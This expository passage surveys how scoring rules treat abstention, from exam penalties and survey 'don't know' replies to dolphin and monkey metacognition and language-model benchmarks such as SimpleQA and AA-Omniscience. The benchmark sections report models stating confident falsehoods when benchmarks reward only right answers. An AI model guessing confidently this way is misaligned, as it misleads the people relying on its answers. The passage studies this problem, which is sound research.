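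Alexis Direr reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model in a 2019 article, summarised by the Paris School of Economics. Direr looked for the marks that give the best estimate of a candidate's ability. On a short test, the weaker candidates' answers are too noisy to be useful, and the best mark for a blank is positive. Even their answers are informative when the test is long, so the best mark for a blank is then negative, to make everyone answer. The model also assumes that candidates dislike losses more than they like gains. This helps the examiner on a short test, because such candidates leave doubtful questions blank without much reward.

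The SAT is a long test, so this argument supports the College Board's decision. But the argument does not help an examiner who wants to know which answers a student doubts.

### Asking people for probabilities

Asking people for a probability should avoid the problem, since nobody has to decide whether to answer, but people first have to learn this unfamiliar way of responding. By 1970, researchers had tried probability answers in fourteen US military training programmes (Shuford, 1970, *Decision-Theoretic Psychometrics*). The participants ranged from new recruits to senior colonels, and they used their schools' existing tests. Most sites allowed between one hour and half a day for instruction.

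According to Shuford, people in every trial learned the method and gave more information than an ordinary test would have. But the report gives few figures, and it comes from the company that was developing the method. Shuford also reports that some trials failed outright, because the researchers kept reducing the preparation to find the least that would work. He recommended a two-day workshop for instructors.

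The researchers had always introduced the method as a way to measure confidence, but in the trials some students said that thinking about feelings of confidence stopped them from thinking about the question. When the researchers stopped using the word "confidence" and talked instead about placing points wisely on the possible answers, people learned the method in less than a quarter of the time. They also spent longer on each question, looking for reasons for and against each answer.

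This was good for teaching, but it changes what the score measures. A student asked how confident they feel that 8,051 is prime may report 40% and move on, but one trying to place points wisely may start dividing. The second student's report then includes what they could work out during the test as well as what they already had in mind.

In *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997), Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo compared seven methods on six criteria. Different groups of examinees used different methods, on tests in four subject areas. Neither probabilities nor any simpler format was best throughout, because the results depended on the subject of the test. Examinees made surprisingly heavy use of each method's special features. More able examinees also judged their own knowledge better, and so could gain more from the new methods. A higher score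 under these methods may therefore reflect better self-knowledge as well as better knowledge of the subject.

Incentives can cause errors. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a scheme that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. In theory, honesty is the best policy under this scheme however risk-averse a person is. They told participants the objective probability of an event and asked them to report it, so any other report was false. When participants had full information about the payments, more than 40% of their reports were false, and the false reports tended towards 50%. Participants were most truthful when the experimenters left out the figures and told them only that honest reporting was in their interest.

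The payments under the Brier version of the scheme suggest how this could happen. Suppose the probability is 70%.

| Report | Chance of the prize if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 79% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 78% |

The two middle columns show that reporting 60% loses 7 points in one case and gains 13 in the other. That can look worthwhile to anyone who forgets that the first case is more than twice as likely. The overall loss is only one percentage point, so people are unlikely to learn from experience that they made a mistake. Danz and colleagues also had people choose directly among such pairs of chances, without asking for any belief, and most did not choose the best pair. So at least some of the false reports came from misjudging the payments rather than from doubt about the probability.

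A strictly proper rule therefore guarantees that honesty is best only for someone who evaluates the payments correctly. An examiner can reduce this problem by telling respondents that honest reports score best, provided they believe it. A respondent who distrusts the examiner would still need to see the formula.

### "Don't know" in surveys

Political scientists disagree about whether a survey should make it easy to say "don't know". A respondent usually gains nothing for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, so theory gives no confidence threshold for answering. Jeffery Mondak argued in *Developing Valid Knowledge Scales* (2001) that the usual knowledge questions therefore measure readiness to guess as well as knowledge, and he wanted interviewers to discourage "don't know" replies. A 2004 study by Mondak and Mary Anderson applied this argument to the finding that men know more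 about politics than women. Baldiga summarises the study as showing that 20–40% of the gap arises because men are more likely to guess where women say "don't know".

In *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"* (2011), Robert Luskin and John Bullock disputed the idea that discouraging "don't know" replies would reveal a much better informed public. They ran experiments in two surveys with national random samples. When interviewers discouraged "don't know", the share of right answers to multiple-choice questions rose a lot, but mostly through lucky guesses. If 30% of respondents say "don't know" to a question with three options, and all of them guess blindly instead, the share of right answers rises by about ten points without anyone knowing more. On open questions, where guesses are rarely right, the increase was real but small.

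The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mondak's point is about comparing people who differ in their readiness to guess, and it can hold even if hardly anyone who says "don't know" has hidden knowledge. Luskin and Bullock's point is about how much the public knows overall. Baldiga's test-takers did have some hidden knowledge, but they withheld answers because of a penalty, which survey respondents don't face.

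Researchers can also pay survey respondents to admit ignorance. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues studied questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to give the answer that favours their own party. Small payments for right answers reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 60%. When they also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the reduction was about 80%.

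If a survey pays only for right answers, a respondent who has no idea loses nothing by giving the answer that flatters their party. If it also pays for "don't know", they give up that payment by doing so. When "don't know" earns a quarter as much as a right answer, a respondent who wants the money should answer only when at least 25% sure. Much of what looked like conflicting beliefs in the unpaid survey was therefore party loyalty or ignorance. The payments may also tempt people to look up the answers, so such experiments need to control for that.

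### Dolphins and monkeys that decline a test

Animals can't follow written instructions, so they have to learn the value of each reply from its consequences. *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the first experiment to give an animal the option not to answer, which J. David Smith and colleagues ran in 1995 with a bottlenose dolphin called Natua. On half of the trials Natua heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and had to touch a "High" response. On the other half he heard a tone between 1,200 and 2,099 hertz and had to touch "Low". He could also decline by touching a third response, which earned no food but moved him on to an easy trial.

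Natua could tell the tones apart until the lower one reached about 2,080 hertz. He declined most often near 2,085 hertz, where he was likely to make a mistake. On hard trials he also swam slowly or waggled his head. Observers who did not know the pitch rated this hesitation, and their ratings varied with pitch in the same way as his rate of declining. Smith recalls in the University at Buffalo's *Evidence Points to Conscious 'Metacognition' in Some Nonhuman Animals* (2009) that when Natua was certain, he swam so fast that his bow wave soaked the researchers' electronics. People who took a similar test in the 1995 study declined in nearly the same pattern.

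Critics soon pointed out that the dolphin could behave this way without any sense of what he knew. Touching "High" or "Low" for tones near 2,085 hertz had often led to errors and seldom to food, so he would have only a weak habit of doing either. Declining led to an easy trial that usually earned food. A simple learner that repeats whatever has earned food in similar circumstances would therefore come to decline tones in that range. Several researchers built mathematical models of such a learner and reproduced the results. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, conceded that some of the experimental designs were open to this criticism, though they thought this kind of learning explained other results poorly.

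Smith, Jackson and Church reply that a tone of 2,085 hertz is too close to 2,100 for the dolphin to recognise it as a separate sound, so the dolphin cannot attach a habit to it. This seems only partly convincing, because in the models habits attach to the animal's inner impression of the tone, and an impression between "high" and "low" could serve as a cue even if no particular sound reliably produces it. They also object that the same models would fit a person who is plainly aware of being unsure. That is true, but it only shows that a good fit cannot settle the question either way.

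Better evidence comes from tests that remove the cue of how hard the test looks. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) showed two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out from several others. On two-thirds of the trials, a monkey could decline the test after the delay but before the test appeared, and get a less preferred food instead. Because the monkey chose before seeing the test, it had to rely on something else, such as whether it remembered the picture.

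On the remaining third of the trials, the monkeys had to take the test. Like Baldiga's compulsory answers, these trials make it possible to estimate how often the monkeys would have been right on the tests they declined. Suppose a monkey is right on 70% of the compulsory tests, accepts 60% of the optional ones and gets 80% of those right. It would have got about 55% of the declined tests right, so it was declining tests it was more likely to get wrong. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that the monkeys were right more often on tests they chose than on tests they had to take.

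Hampton included trials with no picture to remember, to test whether the monkeys had learned to decline after long delays only because long delays had led to errors. The monkeys declined these trials far more often than ordinary trials with the same delay. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* notes that when they accepted a test after a long delay, they remained accurate.

Later experiments addressed other ways reward alone might explain the results. Smith and colleagues held back all feedback until the end of a block of trials, so animals could not connect a reward or penalty with a particular test. In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, Templer and Hampton (2011) changed the conditions after training in two ways that weakened memory and one that strengthened it. The monkeys correctly adjusted their use of the decline response each time.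 A habit tied to the training pictures would not have carried over to the new conditions in this way.

An animal might also decline to answer because it is not strongly drawn to any of the options. To rule this out, experimenters can have the animal judge its answer after giving it. In an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys saw six pictures and then had to pick the one familiar picture out of nine. They then chose between two symbols. One gave a large reward if the answer had been right and nothing otherwise, and the other gave a small reward in either case. The monkeys chose the risky symbol more often after right answers than after errors. Like abstaining, this bet depends on a confidence threshold, but the experimenter also sees the answer.

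As with people, the number of abstentions alone is a poor measure of knowledge. Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed monkeys five pictures in a row and asked which of two had come first. A right answer earned two food pellets, declining earned one, and an error earned none. The threshold was therefore 50%, which is also the success rate of a blind guess between two pictures, so the food alone gave a monkey no reason to decline even when it remembered nothing. Errors also led to a blank screen and a wait, and a dislike of waiting or of risk could have led a monkey to decline. But the monkeys declined more often when the two pictures had appeared close together in the list, and they were also less accurate on those tests. Neither dislike explains that pattern unless the monkeys also had some way to tell which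 tests were hard.

Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor some of their own mental processes. The evidence for capuchin monkeys remains unclear. Hampton (2019) more cautiously calls monkeys "sometimes metacognitive".

Researchers still disagree about what this monitoring is. The philosopher Peter Carruthers and others have argued that an animal could decline a test because it feels anxious or judges the test to be risky, without knowing that it is uncertain. If an animal declines the tests it would fail, including new kinds of test, an examiner can use its abstentions to measure what it knows without settling why it declines. Subias and colleagues add that people may also rely on outward cues when they judge their own knowledge, so an animal's use of such cues does not by itself set it apart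 from a human student.

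## Benchmarks that let language models abstain

An examiner can tell a language model that it may answer "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give credit only for right answers. Researchers call a model's plausible, confident falsehoods hallucinations. For example, in November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, but ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

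### Why most benchmarks reward guessing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers compare models. In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks treated a reply of "I don't know". They chose the ten from four public rankings, including the rankings for SWE-bench, which tests models on repairs to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to rate replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so a reply with invented facts can score higher than an honest "I don't know".

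Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but this does not solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it answered every question wrongly and gave each answer 0% confidence.

Developers decide how readily a language model guesses, and they use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and model versions. A change that makes a model admit ignorance more often tends to lower its accuracy, so the change seems to make the model worse.

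SimpleQA shows the effect clearly because it counts abstentions separately. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a test of short, fact-seeking questions in which a grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Kalai and colleagues gave its 4,326 questions to two small OpenAI models, first without a scoring rule and then with an instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

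| Model and instruction | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without a rule, GPT-5-mini made about a quarter as many errors as o4-mini but was less accurate. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. Assuming its original answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers it added were right, so withholding them had been reasonable.

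SimpleQA includes the F-score among its measures and was not meant to have accuracy as its headline figure. The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on answered questions. It equals 2R/(N + R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers and N is the total number of questions. An extra answer with a probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the score whenever p is more than half the current F-score. GPT-5-mini's F-score without a rule is 0.23, so any guess with more than a 12% chance of being right would raise it on average. This threshold is never above 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest models.

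In 2025 researchers at Google released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of these questions with errors and duplicates removed. Cleaner questions make the counts more trustworthy, but an examiner still has to decide how much to penalize a wrong answer.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

*Why language models hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, begins with an example in which the researchers asked an open-source model for Adam Tauman Kalai's date of birth and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

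Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, then about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would be new to the model, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A model that imitates the text will state a date in these cases about as often as people do. Nothing in its training indicates the right day, so it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Its error rate on birthdays should therefore be at least about 20%, even if the training text contains no errors. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because many texts repeat these facts.

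In the supplement, Kalai and colleagues prove this by imagining that someone draws the missing dates at random only after training ends. This doesn't change the model, because its training didn't depend on those dates.

The theorem does not show that hallucinations are inevitable. It assumes a weak form of calibration, in which responses to which the model assigns a fairly high probability appear about as often in its output as in the training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would break this assumption and make no errors. Later training can also break it by teaching a model to abstain more often than people do in the training text. The theorem also doesn't explain every hallucination. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most real publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suspect that models store such facts poorly.

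The argument also applies only to facts that follow no pattern, such as the stranger's birthday. It doesn't apply to whether 8,051 is prime, because a model could work out the answer even if the number never appeared in its training text.

### Stating the scoring in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks and adding the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. For a threshold of 0.75, examiners can write in the prompt that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that an abstention earns 75% of the credit. For a threshold of 0, they write that only right answers count and that the model should guess if unsure.

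The rule should be stated partly because some errors do more harm than others. An invented acronym matters less than an invented load limit for an elevator. In the published rules for its models, OpenAI ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but assigns no numbers. A model given only the question is not told how cautious the examiner wants it to be, so it can lose points by being too cautious or not cautious enough, even if it judges its own knowledge perfectly.

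The drawback is that real users rarely state a threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use in this respect, and could show whether a model can identify without being told when an error would be serious.

### The case study

Kalai and colleagues wanted to find out which kind of test encourages developers to reduce hallucinations, so they tried a simple mitigation on four leading models of the time.

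1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

They ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with a closed rubric (no stated rule) and with open rubrics for thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The table gives the average score per question, first without and then with the mitigation. At L = 0 the score is accuracy.

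| Model | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The mitigation lowers every model's accuracy under a closed rubric, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Under an open rubric, it raises every model's score at every penalty, including 3 and 9.

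The two closed-rubric columns score the same answers in different ways, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. GPT-5 was right on 49% of the questions and wrong on 44%. With the mitigation it was right on 42% and wrong on 14%. The mitigation therefore removed about 7 right answers and 30 wrong ones per hundred questions, which means about a fifth of the withheld answers were right. That fraction was highest for Gemini 3 Pro, at about a third. Withholding these answers raises the score at any threshold above that fraction, so the mitigation would have raised all four closed-rubric scores under even a modest error penalty.

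Abstaining can't raise accuracy, so it doesn't explain the gains at L = 0 with an open rubric. For this condition, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. They could do so because they knew from the rubric that errors carried no penalty. A developer who knew that a closed test counted only right answers could have made the same change, so this part of the result depends less on the open rubric than it appears to in the table.

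Stating the rule also helped without any mitigation. At L = 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 just because the prompt mentioned the reward for abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5, which had left about a third of the questions unanswered, gained 9 points of accuracy when told to guess. But none of the four models was cautious enough at the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9. Without the mitigation, they all scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The prompt stated the threshold each time, but fewer than 75% of their answers were right at L = 3 and fewer than 90% at L = 9.

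The study shows that accuracy gives developers a reason to reject such a mitigation, but not that they actually reject it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA. Developers might also avoid this mitigation because it needs three model calls per question.

### AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to penalize errors. The test appeared in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including tax and case law, anatomy, and programming libraries. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models must answer without web search or other tools.

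The prompt tells a model to give just the answer, or to make clear that it does not know, because this is better than a wrong answer. The prompt therefore ranks the outcomes but doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, which is 1. A model that took the prompt as a request for near-certainty would withhold answers with a 60% chance of being right, and would score lower on average than if it had given them.

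Another language model, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is R − W as a percentage of all questions. The grader's instructions include the question of who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. If a model replies that it doesn't know but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer. The score therefore does not include partial knowledge that a model offers while abstaining.

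Only three of the 36 models in the first round scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. Readers can recalculate the scores for other penalties from the published accuracies and hallucination rates, including those in the launch article by Jackson and colleagues, but the results are approximate because the published figures are rounded. The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not answer correctly.

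| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 20 | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 19 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 14 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 5 | −6 | −50 |

The penalty of 1 is arbitrary, and changing it changes which model leads the table. Grok 4 and GPT-5 lead with no penalty for errors, Claude 4.1 Opus leads at L = 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, which knows far less than the others, leads at L = 3. Jackson and colleagues consider a penalty of 0.5 because a model that abstained from everything would have ranked high at L = 1. But 0.5 is just as arbitrary, and it would lower the threshold for answering to one third.

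Publishing both the accuracy and the hallucination rate largely answers the objection, because readers can then apply whatever penalty suits their use. But these figures don't show how a model would have behaved if the prompt had stated that penalty, and stating a penalty made a considerable difference in the case study by Kalai and colleagues.

### One year of results

Scores rose quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, mainly because its accuracy was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a new version in October 2026, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the following leaders as of early November.

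| | November 2025 | Version 1.1, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Best net score | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Highest accuracy | 39% (Grok 4, GPT-5) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Lowest hallucination rate | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis says this lowered most models' scores, so the change probably hides some of the progress. Its last results on the old questions support this, with GPT-6 Astra first at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 next at 43, about 40 points above the best score at launch. Unlike most models, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on the new version, with 46.

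MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the old questions, at 1%. A low rate is therefore weak evidence of how much a model knows, and that includes the 4% in the table for Gemini 4 Argon.

The leading models on version 1.1 reached their scores in different ways. Based on the published figures, Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on 5%, while Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% and wrong on 22%. Claude Fable 5.1 would therefore score higher than Gemini 4 Carbon at penalties below about 0.5 and lower at penalties above that. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat the always-abstain baseline even at L = 9. The models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 did not do so on SimpleQA, though its questions are different.

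Artificial Analysis publishes only a tenth of the questions, so that developers can't train their models on the rest. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, which suggests that publishing questions has not generally raised models' scores on them.

Developers have begun to report net scores too. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests on SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and an internal set of hard questions. The key measure is right answers minus wrong answers. On the internal set, the model was right 60.1% of the time, unsure 12.9% and wrong 27%, for a net score of about 33. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Accuracy alone would therefore rank Mythos 5.1 higher, but its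 reported net score was slightly lower.

### How abstentions enter an overall ranking

Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests can change much while the main rankings still reward guessing. AA-Omniscience now counts towards such a ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, but the index doesn't use its net score. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the index instead gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%.

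This combination can lower a model's index score when it gives a right answer. A model with 68 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, much like Claude Fable 5.1, has a hallucination rate of 22/32, or 68.8%. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had withheld, its accuracy rises by 1 point, which adds 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate rises to 22/31, or 71.0%, which subtracts 0.11. The index falls slightly, whereas the net score would rise by a full point. For a model that makes few errors, the penalty is much smaller and a right answer still raises the index.

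The index also includes questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which are still scored by accuracy. In a separate index, Artificial Analysis uses a multiple-choice version of that exam with an option to decline, which is closer to what Kalai and colleagues recommend.

### Graders' errors and refusals

All these scores depend on a language model that marks the answers. It compares each answer with a reference answer, so it needs no expertise in the subject, but it can still misjudge whether the two mean the same thing. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long, wrong solutions to mathematical problems. AA-Omniscience reduces this risk by asking for dates, names and numbers, but this makes some marking decisions harsh. For example, the grader has to reject "1.5" when the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a programming library.

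An error penalty of L points makes grading mistakes lower the score more, because a model loses 1 + L points when the grader marks its right answer as wrong. If a model is right on 60% of the questions and the grader marks one in fifty of those right answers as wrong, the score drops by about 2.4 points per 100 questions at L = 1 and by 12 at L = 9.

Changing the grader can also change the results. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the AA-Omniscience grader from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna after checking the new grader against human judgment. This and other updates made that day changed most models' Intelligence Index scores by less than a point, though one model gained 2.7 points. AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index, so its scores may have changed more.

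The grades also don't distinguish refusal from ignorance, because the grader's instructions put refusals and empty replies in the same category as "I don't know". A model may refuse a question about drugs or computer security because of its safety rules, even though it knows the answer. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones and abstains on 20 questions. If its developer then adds a safety filter that blocks 10 of the right answers, its net score falls from 40 to 30 and its hallucination rate from 50% to 40%. The model now seems to know less and to be better at admitting ignorance, though neither its knowledge nor its judgment of what it knows has changed. A separate grade for refusals would distinguish them from ignorance whenever the model gives its reason for declining.

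## Whether language models' abstentions and stated confidence reflect what they know

A student's blank is evidence of doubt only if the student knows the scoring rule and responds to it, and the same is true of a language model's "I don't know". Moon sets out what a model needs in order to follow a stated rule and gain from it:

1. Abstention is an available reply, meaning one the model will actually give.
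2. The model compares a probability of being right with the stated threshold t.
3. The model has a usable estimate of that probability and bases its decision on it.

A prompt that names the abstention reply only makes that reply available, but it can still sharply increase the number of abstentions. An examiner who looks only at that number may therefore conclude that the model is following the rule when it is reacting to the wording.

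### Small models that abstain without applying the threshold

Moon tested four small open language models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The resulting 12 versions answered short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects.

The prompt was an open rubric in the wording of Kalai and colleagues, with t points for abstaining. In half the conditions, Moon added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rates on 500 questions.

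| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the penalty for errors, but abstention fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it.

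A model that gave nearly all its answers a credence below 50% could follow the rule and still abstain equally often at every threshold. With the added line, the released version of OLMo 3 behaved as if its credence was below 50% on 483 of the 500 questions. Its best guesses on those were right 32% of the time, so such low credences would have been plausible. Moon therefore also used the consistency test described earlier, which checks whether a model declines a question at one threshold but answers it at a higher one. Without the added line, the models failed this test on 13.5% of the questions on average, and one version failed it on 40%. Only erratic decisions, or beliefs that shift with the stated threshold, could produce these failures.

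The wording of the rule mattered more than the threshold. At t = 0.75, without the added line, the models abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. When the prompt included a sentence allowing them to say "I don't know" but gave no threshold, they abstained 55% of the time.

To find where the process fails, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. A model told "70%" should give the answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt posed the same choice abstractly, without a question or an answer. So for most of these models, a better estimate of the probability would not have been enough to make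 them follow the rule.

Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when Moon supplied the probability. But increasing t from 0.5 to 0.9 raised their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could at least partly compare a given number with a threshold, but they hardly applied the threshold to their own answers.

At t = 0.75, without the added line, all 12 small versions scored below the always-abstain baseline. OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, scored well above it, although its abstention rate also stayed nearly constant as t rose. A good score at one threshold is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the rule.

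### How larger models respond to stated stakes

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 the choice to answer or refuse questions. A right answer or a refusal scored 0 and a wrong answer lost a point, so refusing could never score worse than answering. The models still refused only 6–42% of the questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. When the researchers offered the same payoffs as a pure gamble, with no question to answer, the models refused 93–99% of the time.

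The models could evidently reason about stakes, but seldom did so while answering a question. Wu and colleagues therefore split the task into separate calls, in which the model answered, estimated its confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer. With an error penalty of 8, this raised GPT-4o's average score on GPQA from −3.21 to −0.05 per question. Asking for the same steps within a single reply seldom helped. When the error penalty was low, the separate calls slightly lowered the average score, because the models still refused questions on which even a blind guess was worth making.

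Later models were not much more responsive to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

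Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from multiple-choice maths questions, so that abstaining was the only sensible reply. GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong option about 13% of the time on questions it had solved in every earlier run, whether the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. The instructions had a larger effect, with the rate falling from 23.5% when the prompt mentioned only the penalty to 12.8% when it also told the model to abstain if no option was valid.

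*I-CALM* varied all three payoffs for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The researchers also collected a best guess after every abstention, so they could count how many right and wrong answers the model had withheld. The fourth column below, calculated from the payoffs, gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected payoff than abstaining.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer if confidence exceeds | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
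| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | never | 78% | 32% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 changed almost nothing, though it should have made the model abstain on nearly every question. A huge reward for abstaining had a clear effect, but the model still answered when it had nothing to gain by answering. This seems to conflict with Moon's results, since t in Moon's prompts is also a reward for abstaining. Moon's interpretation is that whether abstaining earns a reward affects models more than the size of the reward.

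The clearest evidence of a partial response comes from Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions and told models to abstain if their confidence was below T%, with T ranging from 0 to 100. They had already measured each model's confidence without an abstention option. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose, and more on questions where its confidence was low, but it did not switch at the right point. By the fitted model, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when

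T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it switched from answering to abstaining at T = 46, although it should have kept answering until T = 80. When its confidence was below 54%, it usually abstained even at T = 0. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at T = 10, even though a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. The other three models departed from the rule in different ways. Gemma 3 27B hardly abstained until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases of the prompt and kept the most effective one.

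Kumaran and colleagues also identified the pattern of activity inside Gemma that distinguishes questions it is confident about from those it is not, and added or subtracted that pattern while the model was answering. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed towards high confidence. Its abstentions therefore depend on an internal signal that works like confidence.

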